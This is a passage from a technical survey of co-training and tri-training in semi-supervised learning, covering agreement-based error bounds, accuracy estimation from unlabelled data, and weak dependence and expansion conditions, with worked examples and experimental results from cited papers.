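The bound also requires a lot of data. With three labels, rules of 200 bits in total, $\delta = 0.05$ and an observed disagreement of 2%, the full bound is 13% for 10,000 examples per label, 5.2% for 100,000 and 3.0% for a million. Constant rules fail the theorem's condition because a label that $h_2$ never uses has $n_i = 0$ and an unlimited sampling margin.

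Everything in the bound can be computed from unlabelled data, but conditional independence is still an assumption. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the type of a phrase, such as a person or a place, partly determines the contexts in which it can appear, so phrase and context may be nearly independent once the type is known. They concede that independence holds at best approximately in practice.

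### Why a few true labels are still needed

The theorem matches each answer with a true class, but not necessarily with the class of the same name. As in Blum and Mitchell's two-class case, two rules that both reverse every label agree with each other as often as the two correct rules do, so unlabelled data determine the labels only up to a permutation of their names. Two labels allow two permutations, three allow six, and ten allow more than 3.6 million.

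In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) can therefore estimate only a classifier's "optimistic" error from unlabelled data, which is the lowest error under any permutation of the labels. It equals the true error if the classifier is at least roughly aligned with the correct labels.

A few true labels can settle which permutation is right. Suppose agreement has narrowed a two-label learner's error rate to either 5% or 95%. A majority vote over three random labelled examples picks the right alternative 99.3% of the time. If the alternatives are 20% and 80%, the same test needs 11 examples to be right 98.8% of the time. The number of labels needed depends on the learner's accuracy, not the complexity of its rule, which is why unlabelled data can save so much labelling. With more than two classes, the labelled examples must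 also cover every class, except perhaps one that can be inferred by elimination.

### Agreement as a training objective

If agreement implies accuracy, a learner can search directly for rules that agree. Blum and Mitchell suggested choosing the two rules that disagree least on unlabelled examples while fitting the labelled ones. In *Unsupervised Models for Named Entity Classification* (1999), two years before the bound, Collins and Singer turned this suggestion into a function that an algorithm could minimise.

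They classified names in *New York Times* articles as people, organisations or locations. One view was the spelling of the name, and the other was its context in the sentence. In "says Mr. Cooper, a vice president of", "Mr." in the spelling and "president" in the context both indicate a person. They had about 89,000 unlabelled names and started from seven rules instead of labelled examples. For example, one rule labelled any name containing "Mr." as a person, and another labelled California as a location.

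For two labels, written as $+1$ and $-1$, each classifier $j$ gives an example a score $g_j$, and the sign of the score is its answer $f_j$. The objective is

$$Z = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \left(e^{-y g_1} + e^{-y g_2}\right) + \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \left(e^{-f_2 g_1} + e^{-f_1 g_2}\right).$$

Each term is at least 1 when the score has the wrong sign or contradicts the other classifier, so $Z$ is at least the total number of errors the two classifiers make on labelled examples plus twice their number of disagreements on unlabelled ones. The terms also depend on confidence. A score of 2 adds 0.14 to the sum if the other classifier agrees and 7.4 if it doesn't. Their algorithm, CoBoost, holds one classifier fixed and uses its answers as pseudo-labels while it adds a simple rule to the other, then swaps the two.

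Agreement alone was not enough to make this work. One feature recorded which of two grammatical constructions a name appeared in, so it applied to every example but did little to distinguish types of name. CoBoost picked it early, which let both classifiers label every example. They then agreed by giving almost every name the same label. Collins and Singer removed the feature and made the algorithm choose rules for people, organisations and locations in turn, so that no label could dominate. Dasgupta and colleagues' condition that the gap be positive for every label guards against the same failure.

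Collins and Singer compared several methods on 877 test names that belonged to one of the three types:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "organisation" | 45.8% |
| Yarowsky's algorithm | 81.3% |
| Yarowsky's algorithm, adding few rules per round | 91.2% |
| Co-training with lists of rules | 91.3% |
| CoBoost | 91.1% |

In the version with lists of rules, the spelling and context lists both labelled about half of the unlabelled names, and they agreed on 99.25% of those. Collins and Singer suggest that this high agreement may well explain the method's success. Their results count against this explanation, because the cautious version of Yarowsky's algorithm came within 0.1 points, or about one name, without separating the views. On this task, the improvement over Yarowsky's original algorithm seems to have come from adding rules slowly.

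The 99.25% agreement also does not show that accuracy was equally high. If the rate held for each label and the views were conditionally independent, the bound would put the error rate below 0.8%, ignoring sampling error. But that bound would apply only to the names that both lists labelled, while the 91.3% figure covers the whole test set.

### What a third learner adds

Two learners' agreement rate can limit their error rates but not determine them. If two learners agree on 74% of examples, they could be 90% and 80% accurate, or 98% and 75%. Three learners form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) solves these equations for the case where there are two possible labels and the learners' errors are independent.

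The solution is simplest in terms of $s_i = 1 - 2e_i$, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect learner. If $a_{ij}$ is the agreement rate of learners $i$ and $j$, independence gives

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = s_i s_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}.$$

Suppose learners 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

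$$s_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8, \qquad s_2 = \frac{0.48}{0.8} = 0.6, \qquad s_3 = \frac{0.32}{0.8} = 0.4.$$

These correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. With just the first two learners, we could have concluded only that each is wrong at most 26% of the time.

Taking the negative square root gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which fit the same agreement rates. This is the permutation problem again, and Platanios and colleagues rule out the second solution by assuming that all three learners are better than chance. Assuming this about one learner would be enough, because positive products mean that all three accuracies are on the same side of 50%.

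With more learners, the products form a table whose rows are multiples of one another, except on the diagonal. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same kind of structure in the covariances between classifiers to estimate the classifiers' accuracies and combine their answers.

Steinhardt and Liang extend the three-view result to any number of classes and to error measures that take confidence into account. Their method uses how the three views' outputs vary together to recover how often each class occurs and how each view's output depends on the class, up to a permutation of the classes. The amount of data it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes, and grows without limit as the outputs become unrelated to the label. The formula above shows the reason for the second effect. A learner that is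 51% accurate has $s = 0.02$, so even a tiny error in a measured agreement rate can exceed that learner's contribution to the rate.

They tested the method on composite digits, each built from three images of the same digit, with each image supplying every third pixel. The estimates stayed accurate when they dimmed the test images, but building the digits this way guaranteed that the views were independent. In ordinary images, the views would be correlated because people write a 4 in different ways. The method can account for this if the views are independent within each way of writing the digit and the classifier's outputs contain enough information to tell those ways apart.

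The three-learner formula can give badly wrong estimates when learners share errors. Suppose all three learners are 80% accurate, but the first two are copies of each other. The copies always agree, and each agrees with the third on 68% of examples. The formula then gives $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ and $s_3 = 0.36$, so the copies appear to be 100% accurate and the independent learner only 68%. Two language models with similar training could resemble these copies, depending on how much their errors overlap.

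Platanios and colleagues found substantial overlap in the errors of NELL's classifiers. NELL learns facts from web pages, and its classifiers decide whether a phrase names, for example, a river or a fruit. One classifier uses the phrase's spelling, and the others use the adjectives, the verbs or the general phrases that occur with it. NELL's designers had worked hard to make the classifiers' errors independent. Across 15 categories, though, two classifiers were wrong together about nine times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The three-learner formula's estimates differed from the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible, falling below 0 or above 50%.

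The simple two-learner bound may still hold. If two classifiers are each wrong on 3% of examples, and their errors coincide nine times as often as they would if independent, both are wrong on 0.81% of examples. This is 27% of each one's errors, well under half, so they disagree on 4.4% of examples, which is more than their true error rate.

Platanios and colleagues instead treat independence as a preference. Four classifiers have 15 unknown error rates, counting the rates at which each group of them is wrong together, but only 11 agreement rates to determine them. Among the solutions that fit, the method chooses the one in which the errors are closest to independent. Its estimates for NELL were off by only 0.5 points on average, although it also used a fourth classifier in that comparison. On a harder task, telling from brain scans which of two story passages someone was reading, its estimates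 were off by an average of 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

A preference for independence can't detect errors that all the learners share. If the classifiers always agree, error rates of zero fit the agreement rates perfectly and involve no dependence, so the method selects them even if the classifiers are all wrong. Logical constraints can sometimes reveal such errors. A later paper with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), adds rules such as that two categories exclude each other. If the classifiers all place a phrase in both categories, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

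## Weaker conditions than independence, and where co-training failed

Conditional independence is hard to arrange even deliberately, as NELL's designers found, but co-training may not need full independence. For one learner to teach another, the first must be able to label examples that the second can't, and those examples must be varied enough for the second to learn more than a small part of the class. From 2002 onwards, theorists looked for weaker conditions that still provide such examples.

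### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, considered independence far too restrictive for real data and proposed a relaxation called weak dependence. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state it for the positive examples, such as the course pages. Let $S_1$ be any set of page texts that occur on course pages, and $S_2$ any set of link texts that occur with them. For some fixed $\alpha > 0$,

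$$\Pr[x_2 \in S_2 \mid x_1 \in S_1] \ge \alpha \Pr[x_2 \in S_2].$$

Independence is the case $\alpha = 1$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 30% of course pages have links that mention databases. Then in any group of course pages chosen by their text, at least 6% must have such links. The group can be unrepresentative, but no common kind of link can be nearly absent from it.

That is enough for co-training to work in a single exchange. Suppose the page learner is confident about a small group of course pages, and the link learner trains on them until it misses only 1% of the group. The links it misses can be at most $1/\alpha$ times as common among all course pages as in the group, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ it misses at most 5% of all course pages. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee.

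The condition also leaves open how to find the rules in a reasonable time. *Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators Under Weak Dependence* (Blum and Mansour, 2017) gave the first efficient algorithm for the case where a flat boundary through the origin separates the classes in each view. The algorithm needs a gap between the classes that isn't too small, and one labelled example to determine which class is on which side of the boundary.

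Weak dependence is still a strong assumption. If even one kind of page text never occurs with one kind of link text, $\alpha$ is zero. For example, links to a compilers page presumably never read "databases course".

### Expansion

Balcan and colleagues needed much less. In their model a learner is either confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ now be the sets on which the two learners are confident. The positive examples are $\varepsilon$-expanding if, for every possible pair of such sets,

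$$\Pr[\text{exactly one confident}] \ge \varepsilon \min\big(\Pr[\text{both confident}],\ \Pr[\text{neither confident}]\big).$$

One learner can help the other only on the kind of example that the left-hand side describes. The condition guarantees a supply of these examples until the learners have covered the whole class.

For a small example, suppose the course pages fall into six groups by their text and six by their links, and each learner treats all members of a group alike. Arrange the groups in a ring, so that page group 1 occurs with link groups 1 and 2, page group 2 with link groups 2 and 3, and so on, until page group 6 occurs with link groups 6 and 1. The twelve combinations are equally common. For comparison, take two separate rings of three page groups and three link groups each. Every group still has two neighbours, but nothing connects the halves. The page learner starts out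 confident about page group 1, and the learners take turns:

| Step | Groups covered, one ring of six | Groups covered, two rings of three |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 page group | 1 page group |
| Link learner trains | 2 link groups | 2 link groups |
| Page learner trains | 3 page groups | 3 page groups |
| Link learner trains | 4 link groups | 3 link groups |
| Page learner trains | 5 page groups | 3 page groups |
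| Link learner trains | 6 link groups | 3 link groups |
| Page learner trains | 6 page groups | 3 page groups |

In the single ring, the worst case is a stretch of three page groups and the three link groups between and beside them. Both learners are then confident on five of the twelve combinations, neither is confident on another five, and exactly one is confident on the remaining two, so $\varepsilon = 2/5$. In the divided graph, the learners reach a point where both are confident on half of the examples and neither is confident on the other half. Since there are no examples on which exactly one learner is confident, $\varepsilon = 0$ and the process stalls, with the learners in perfect agreement but only half the class found.

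The single ring fails weak dependence because page group 1 never occurs with link group 4. Expansion is therefore a much weaker condition, but it makes co-training slower. One exchange is enough under independence or weak dependence, while in the ring confidence spreads by only a constant number of groups per exchange. In a ring of 600 page groups, $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.003 and covering the ring would take 300 exchanges. Coverage grows much faster in a randomly connected graph. If each page group occurs with three link groups chosen at random, the graph very probably expands well, and early on coverage grows by a roughly constant factor per round.

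Balcan and colleagues proved a bound on the number of rounds. If at least one learner is initially confident on a share $\rho$ of the examples, and the target error is $\tau$, then

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon\rho}\right)$$

rounds are enough. Until both learners are confident on half the positive examples, that shared region grows by a factor of at least $1 + \varepsilon/16$ per round. After that, the part still missing halves at least every $8/\varepsilon$ rounds. Blum and Mitchell's theorem covered only a single exchange, although their algorithm ran for 30 rounds, so this was the first rigorous analysis to explain why repeating the exchange should help.

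Expansion is also close to necessary, since co-training can get stuck at any pair of confident sets that doesn't expand. It isn't strictly necessary, because the definition requires every pair of sets to expand, even pairs the learners would never reach.

### Confident but never wrong

Balcan and colleagues weaken the condition on the data but need a stronger one on the learners. Each learner must be able to learn from positive examples alone and must never confidently label a negative example as positive. One such learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive points it has seen. If the true region is a rectangle, the learner's guess always lies inside it, so it may miss positive points but never includes a negative one. Blum and Mitchell's theorem did not need this condition, because under independence a learner could average out a teacher's random mistakes.

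Without this requirement, wrong labels spread as readily as right ones. Balcan and colleagues traced the effect with a rough model. Let $c$ be the share of positive examples that the learners cover and $o$ the share of negative examples that they wrongly cover, and let the two views belong to different classes on a share $\eta$ of examples. Then

$$\Delta c = \varepsilon c(1-c) + \eta\,\Delta o, \qquad \Delta o = \varepsilon o(1-o) + \eta\,\Delta c,$$

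where $\Delta$ is the change in one round and neither share can exceed 1. Here is a run with $\varepsilon = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and equally common classes, starting from 1% of the positive examples and no mistakes:

| Round | Positives covered | Negatives wrongly covered | Confident labels that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 0.3% | 98% | 57% |
| 6 | 47% | 1.7% | 97% | 73% |
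| 8 | 92% | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| 9 | 99% | 14% | 88% | 93% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% | 79% | 87% |
| 12 | 100% | 70% | 59% | 65% |

The errors also grow exponentially, although they look negligible for most of the run, and they keep growing after the learners have run out of positive examples to find. With equally common classes, accuracy should peak at about $c + o = 1$ and then fall. Balcan and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations with 5,000 groups per class in each view, three random neighbours per group, and noise rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Stopping at the peak would require labels to measure accuracy.

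### What independence does on its own

Expansion provides only some of the benefits of independence. In *Supervised Learning and Co-training*, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) isolated one benefit of independence by working out how many labels a learner would need with two independent views but no unlabelled data.

Their answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of rules, a measure of its richness: the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Leaving out logarithmic and some other factors, the number of labels needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ is:

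| Setting | Labels needed | With $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| No special assumption | $d/\epsilon$ | 1,000 |
| Two independent views, no unlabelled data | $d/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 100 |
| Two independent views, plentiful unlabelled data | 1 | 1 |

The middle row assumes two equally rich sets of rules. It needs fewer labels because the two learners are rarely uncertain about the same example. A learner counts an example as uncertain when rules that fit all its labelled examples classify it differently. If each view leaves about 10% of examples uncertain and the views are independent, only about 1% are uncertain in both, and at least one learner can safely classify each of the others. So each learner needs only enough labels for an error of about 10%. For the examples that are uncertain in both views, one strategy that Darnstädt and colleagues analyse is to guess the class that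 was rarer in the sample. The labels give more information about the common class, so a doubtful example may well come from the rarer one.

They then showed that expansion need not give any such saving. In their case, taken from Balcan and colleagues, a positive example is a random point in a $d$-dimensional box, and its second view is the same point with one randomly chosen coordinate redrawn. The two views are nearly identical, yet they expand at a rate of about $1/d$. If the first view falls where the learner is uncertain, the second usually does too. A learner that has only labelled data and must never be confidently wrong therefore needs on the order of $d/\epsilon$ labels, as many as it would need without a second view.

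With enough unlabelled data, one label is sufficient under expansion too, provided both classes expand. Both conditions let labels reach the whole class, but independence also keeps the learners from often being wrong about the same examples. Because expansion doesn't guarantee this, Balcan and colleagues have to rule out confident mistakes separately.

### How different the learners must be

Wang and Zhou (2007), in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, dropped the views altogether and looked at how often the learners' answers differ. Suppose learner 1 has an error rate of at most $a$ and learner 2 of at most $b$, both after training on $l$ labelled examples. Learner 1 then labels $u$ further examples for learner 2. If the retrained learner 2 disagrees with learner 1 at a rate of $d$, its new error bound is

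$$b' = b + \frac{u}{l}(a - d),$$

or zero if that is negative. The bound improves only if $d$ exceeds $a$, so the learners have to differ more often than the teacher may be wrong. With 50 labelled examples, 100 pseudo-labels, $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.25$, the formula gives 15% for a disagreement rate of 25%, and 35% for a disagreement rate of 15%. The source of the difference doesn't matter. It can be two views, two learning algorithms or two settings of one algorithm.

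The theorem is a weak guarantee because its conditions are hard to meet together. The product $lb$ must be at least $\ln(|H|/\delta)$, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. It must also stay below a limit that is about 3.5 when the expected number of wrong pseudo-labels is at most 160, and that limit rises only logarithmically. With two candidate rules and $\delta = 0.05$, the minimum is already 3.7. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, start instead from the bound for learning with noisy labels and again conclude that learners can improve each other if they disagree enough at the start.

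Their second theorem from 2007 explains why the improvement ends. When $u$ is much larger than $l$, learner 2 trains almost entirely on learner 1's answers, so it imitates learner 1 and has about the same error rate. Two learners can therefore agree because one has copied the other's mistakes. This is consistent with the bound of Dasgupta and colleagues, in which low disagreement means low error, because that bound requires independent views.

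In one experiment, Wang and Zhou paired a support vector machine with each of two other learners, using the page text from Blum and Mitchell's course data. All the learners started from 12 labelled pages.

| Partner | Partner's initial error | Initial disagreement | Support vector machine's error, before → after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 13.9% | 1.8% | 13.7% → 12.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 13.3% | 6.9% | 13.7% → 9.7% |

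The partners were about equally accurate at the start, so the larger gain probably comes from the larger difference. But the first theorem doesn't explain that gain, because a disagreement rate of 6.9% is well below either learner's error rate. Wang and Zhou argue separately that learners this similar can still improve if there are few pseudo-labels relative to true ones.

Co-training can also improve only the weaker of the two learners. On a set of chess endgames with 130 labelled positions, naive Bayes's error fell from 18.2% to 12.8% when it was paired with a support vector machine, while the support vector machine's error rose from 8.7% to 9.0%.

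The 2017 paper also covers insufficient views, which the earlier theorems had excluded. Suppose 10% of pages have only the link text "click here", and half of those are course pages. The link learner then cannot get below 5% error, however many pseudo-labels it trains on. It can still supply pseudo-labels for the other 90% to the page learner, which may be able to classify the remaining pages from their words, as probably happened in Blum and Mitchell's experiment.

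### Which conditions failed in practice

*Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (Nigam and Ghani, 2000) was the first broad test of the independence condition. On text with a natural split into two independent views, methods that used the split outperformed methods that ignored it. When there was no natural split, Nigam and Ghani divided the features at random, and co-training could still outperform methods that used no split. The random halves had no natural reason to be independent, but text contains many redundant clues, so each half could still be sufficient for classification.

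Pierce and Cardie (2001) tried co-training on a larger language task, finding noun phrases in text. The pseudo-labels got worse as they accumulated, and accuracy could fall if the process ran to convergence. The learners violated the condition that they never be confidently wrong. Wang and Zhou instead attribute the decline to the learners becoming so similar that combining them reinforced their shared errors. Both explanations may be right, but similarity alone explains only why learners stop improving, while the spread of wrong labels also explains why they get worse.

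Krogel and Scheffer (2004) used co-training to predict the functions of yeast genes, but the views were dependent, and co-training made the results worse. When two views mostly lead to the same mistakes, the learners can correct few of each other's.

In *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, Du, Ling and Zhou (2010) tried to check the conditions beforehand on 30 standard data sets, most of them not text. They measured a sufficiency gap, which is how far a classifier falls short of 100% accuracy when it uses either view alone or both together. They also measured a dependence gap, which is how much better one can predict a feature in one view from the other view, within a class, than by always guessing the feature's most common value. Both gaps are zero in the ideal case. For the course pages, the sufficiency gap was 0.12 and the dependence gap was 0.15.

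They split the features of each data set at random 20 times, ran co-training from a small labelled set, and tested whether it beat training on the labelled set alone. Over the 600 splits, the average gaps, measured with all the labels, were:

| Result of co-training | Splits | Sufficiency gap | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 137 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| No significant difference | 331 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
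| Significantly worse | 132 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

So co-training hurt about as often as it helped. The losing splits differ from the ties only in dependence, while the winning splits are better on both measures. Co-training always won when the sufficiency gap was below 0.08 and the dependence gap below 0.22, but only two of the 30 data sets had any such splits. In one of them, every single feature predicted the class with more than 79% accuracy. On the chess endgames, where most single features were only about 55% accurate, co-training lost with all 20 splits, so insufficient views seem the more likely cause there.

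Du and colleagues searched for the split of features that minimised the sum of the two gaps, again using all the labels. With these splits, co-training won on 13 data sets, tied on 16 and lost on one, compared with 5 wins, 17 ties and 8 losses for random splits. This search is not a practical way to choose a split, because anyone who has all the labels doesn't need co-training.

When they repeated the search using only the small labelled sets, which held 0.2% to 2% of the data, the measurements became useless. For example, 2% of the 155 hepatitis records is about three. A classifier can't learn to predict one feature from others with so few examples, so the dependence gap came out as zero for 28 of the 30 data sets, whatever the real dependence. The sufficiency gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.56 and was no longer clearly related to whether co-training worked.

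Du and colleagues confirmed the problem on an artificial data set. They built it from two views of ten features each, sufficient and independent by design, and then mixed the features together. With 1,000 labelled examples, the search put all but one of the 20 features back in the right view. With 20 labelled examples, it produced one view with seven features from the first group and six from the second. On the real data sets, co-training with splits chosen this way won on 8, tied on 17 and lost on 5. The record was the same for a standard method that needs no views and repeatedly estimates class probabilities for every unlabelled example and retrains on them.

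## Tri-training and other methods that need only one view

Most data sets don't come with two views, and a few labelled examples are not enough to find two good ones. The alternative is to show every learner the full description of each example and make the learners themselves different. Wang and Zhou call methods that do this single-view disagreement-based approaches. These methods need a source of difference between the learners, because learners that never disagree are just doing self-training.

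### Two algorithms and a check against the labels

Goldman and Zhou (2000), in *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Unlabeled Data*, paired two different learning algorithms, each of which had to divide the examples into groups that it treats alike. A decision tree does this by applying a series of tests, such as whether a page contains the word "homework". Pages with the same results end up in the same leaf and get the same label.

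With such groups, one can trust a learner's labels in some groups but not others. A tree that is wrong on 25% of pages overall may have one leaf that is nearly always right, and labels from that leaf could help even a more accurate partner. Goldman and Zhou used ten-fold cross-validation to decide which labels to pass on and how to combine the two learners at the end. This method splits the labelled set into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

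With few labels, such measurements are unreliable. If 100 labelled examples fall into 20 leaves, the average leaf has five. A leaf that is 80% accurate will classify all five correctly about a third of the time, and will then look perfect. The procedure is also slow, since each check requires training a learner ten more times.

The learners don't have to use different algorithms. *Semi-Supervised Regression with Co-Training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) used two nearest-neighbour learners for tasks where the label is a number. Each learner predicted an example's value from the most similar labelled examples, and the two differed only in how they measured similarity. To decide which predictions to pass on, Zhou and Li checked how each new pseudo-label affected the predictions for the labelled examples.

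### Two learners that agree teach a third

In the same year, Zhou and Li published *Tri-training*, which works with any learning algorithm and avoids cross-validation. With two learners that disagree, something has to determine which of them to believe. With three, two can outvote the third. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw three bootstrap samples from the labelled set $L$ and train one learner on each.
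2. For each learner, find the unlabelled examples on which the other two agree, and use their shared answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Estimate how often the other two are wrong when they agree, and use this to decide how many of the pseudo-labels the learner may train on, if any.
4. Retrain the learner on all of $L$ plus the accepted pseudo-labels.
5. Return the pseudo-labelled examples to the unlabelled set and repeat from step 2 until no learner changes.
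6. Classify new examples by a majority vote of the three learners.

Step 5 lets the algorithm undo a mistake, which Blum and Mitchell's algorithm could not do. If two learners agree on a wrong label in one round but not in the next, the label disappears from the third learner's training set.

The learners differ because of step 1. With 100 labelled examples, each bootstrap sample is 100 random draws with repetition, so it contains about 63 different examples, and about 40 of those also appear in any one of the other samples. The difference is therefore modest. *Tri-Training* notes that if all three learners were identical, two of them would give the third the same labels it would have given itself.

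### The acceptance test

Step 3 relies on Angluin and Laird's bound for learning from noisy labels, the one behind the earlier figure of 156,000 examples for the "handouts" rule. If a learner trains on $m$ examples with noise rate $\eta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the resulting bound on its error, then

$$m = \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2} = m(1-2\eta)^2.$$

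The constant $c$ depends only on the number of candidate rules and the accepted chance of failure, so the error bound falls as the right-hand side, which Zhou and Li call $u$, rises. More examples increase $u$, and more noise reduces it.

Suppose the learner has $l$ correctly labelled examples, and in round $t$ it gets $n_t$ pseudo-labels, of which a share $e_t$ is wrong. The noise rate of the whole training set is $e_t n_t/(l+n_t)$, which gives

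$$u_t = (l+n_t)\left(1-\frac{2e_t n_t}{l+n_t}\right)^2.$$

Here is what this means for a learner with 100 labelled examples:

| Pseudo-labels | Expected wrong labels | $u$ | Error bound, compared with no pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 at 30% error | 30 | 98 | 101% |
| 1,000 at 30% error | 300 | 227 | 66% |
| 100 at 20% error | 20 | 128 | 88% |
| 133 at 15% error | 19.95 | 160 | 79% |
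| 300 at 15% error | 45 | 240 | 65% |

The second and third rows show why Zhou and Li expected even poor labels to help if there are enough of them. At 30% error, 100 pseudo-labels raise the bound slightly, but 1,000 reduce it by a third.

To make sure that $u$ rises from one round to the next, tri-training accepts a new set of pseudo-labels only if it is larger than the last accepted set and contains fewer expected errors:

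$$n_t > n_{t-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_t n_t < e_{t-1} n_{t-1}.$$

If both conditions hold, the training set has grown and its noise rate has fallen, so $u$ is higher. Both conditions can hold only if the pair's error rate has also fallen.

Suppose the last accepted round added 100 pseudo-labels at 20% error, or 20 expected mistakes. If the pair's error is now 15%, the learner can take at most 133 pseudo-labels, which keeps the expected mistakes below 20 (133 × 0.15 = 19.95). If the pair agrees on 500 examples, the algorithm discards 367 of them at random. If the error later falls to 5%, the limit rises to 398.

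The test is stricter than the theorem requires. In the table, 300 pseudo-labels at 15% error would lower the bound further than 133 would, but the test rejects them because 45 of them are expected to be wrong.

That caution may be justified, because the theorem assumes random noise. Conditional independence ensured this in Blum and Mitchell's proof, but in tri-training all three learners use the same features, so the features that mislead two learners are also available to the third. If the 45 mistakes are all pages of one kind, the third learner can easily learn to misclassify that kind, and the formula for $u$ no longer applies. Limiting the number of wrong labels at least reduces the damage.

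### Measuring how often two learners are wrong together

The test uses $e_t$, the error rate of the answers on which the pair agrees. Zhou and Li estimate it on the labelled set by dividing the number of examples that both learners get wrong by the number on which they agree. If two learners agree on 80 of 100 labelled examples and are both wrong on 12, the estimate is 15%.

Tri-training can count the errors that classifiers share, which can't be done from agreement on unlabelled examples. It therefore needs no assumption about independence at this point, whereas the bounds based on agreement had to assume that shared errors were rare.

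But the error estimate depends on the labelled set. Zhou and Li assume that labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, and they call the estimate heuristic. If someone labelled only the easy pages, the estimate will be too low for the rest. Small counts also make it unreliable. With 80 shared answers, the fall from 20% to 15% in the worked case means only four fewer mistakes, 12 instead of 16, which could easily be chance.

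Another problem is that the error is estimated on labelled examples the learners have already trained on. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each learner remembers every example in its bootstrap sample but is independently wrong on 20% of all others. Both can be wrong only on the 14% of labelled examples that neither has seen. The estimated error is then 0.6%, although 5.9% of the answers the pair agree on for new examples are wrong. The estimate gets worse from the first retraining onwards, because each retrained learner has seen all of $L$. Two such learners make no mistakes on $L$, so their estimated error is zero and the third learner can accept any number of pseudo-labels from them. The test gives real protection only when the learners can't memorise their training set.

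### Results on standard data sets

Zhou and Li tested tri-training on web page classification and on data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning problems. Søgaard (2010) recounts in *Simple semi-supervised training of part-of-speech taggers* that they used decision trees, neural networks and naive Bayes. They report that tri-training used the unlabelled examples effectively, and that the final vote sometimes did better than three learners given the true labels of all those examples. This last result is unlikely to be typical, since the comparison learners had strictly more information.

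*Self-Labeled Techniques for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Triguero, García and Herrera, 2013) later found a much smaller benefit when it compared many methods that train on their own pseudo-labels, using 55 standard data sets. With decision trees as the learners, tri-training beat self-training, but the 90% confidence interval for the median difference was only 0.003 to 0.013, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Co-training with the same kind of tree was, if anything, slightly worse than self-training. So the third learner seems to help, but it adds about 0.01 at most on a typical data set.

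### Teaching only where the third learner disagrees

In tri-training, the third learner would already give most of the labels that the other two pass to it. Søgaard's variant, tri-training with disagreement, adds an example to the third learner's training set only if the other two agree on a label and the third gives a different one. He wanted to strengthen each learner where it is weak, without filling its training set with easy examples.

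These labels are more useful but less reliable. In the earlier example, two learners that were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, were right 94% of the time when they agreed. If a third learner of the same kind also agrees, the shared answer is right 98.5% of the time. If it disagrees, which happens on just under a quarter of the examples that the pair agrees on, the pair is right only 80% of the time. Søgaard's rule keeps only the labels where the third learner disagrees, so the share of wrong ones rises from 6% to 20%. Errors that the first two learners share would raise it further.

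Søgaard tried both versions on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. He started from an existing tagger that was 97.15% accurate and trained three decision trees to learn when to override it. The trees' inputs for each word were the tagger's label and which of about 500 groups of similar words the word belonged to. The training data consisted of 44,472 labelled words and 1,170,811 unlabelled ones.

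| Method | Accuracy | Pseudo-labelled words per learner, largest round |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tagger | 97.15% | – |
| Self-training | 97.26% | – |
| Tri-training | 97.27% | 1,170,811 |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 97.27% | 173 |

Søgaard's version of tri-training left out the acceptance test, so each learner could train on every answer the other two agreed on. In the largest round this was the whole unlabelled set, which means every pair agreed on every word. Selecting by disagreement gave the same accuracy with 173 words, or about one in 6,800.

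Judging by the numbers, the three trees also seem to have been nearly identical. That would explain why tri-training beat self-training by only 0.01 points, or about 13 of the 129,281 test words. When Søgaard repeated the experiment with a weaker tagger, self-training and both versions of tri-training all reached 96.36%, up from 96.31%. Apparently, learners trained on bootstrap samples of a large labelled set, with only two features per word, were too similar to gain much from each other's labels.

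Adding more learners didn't help on this task either. Co-forest, which *A new semi-supervised inductive transfer learning framework* (2021) describes as an extension of tri-training to more classifiers, reached 97.13% in Søgaard's test, slightly below the tagger it started from. Søgaard nevertheless concludes that all four of his semi-supervised methods improved on the tagger.

### Neural networks and a change of domain

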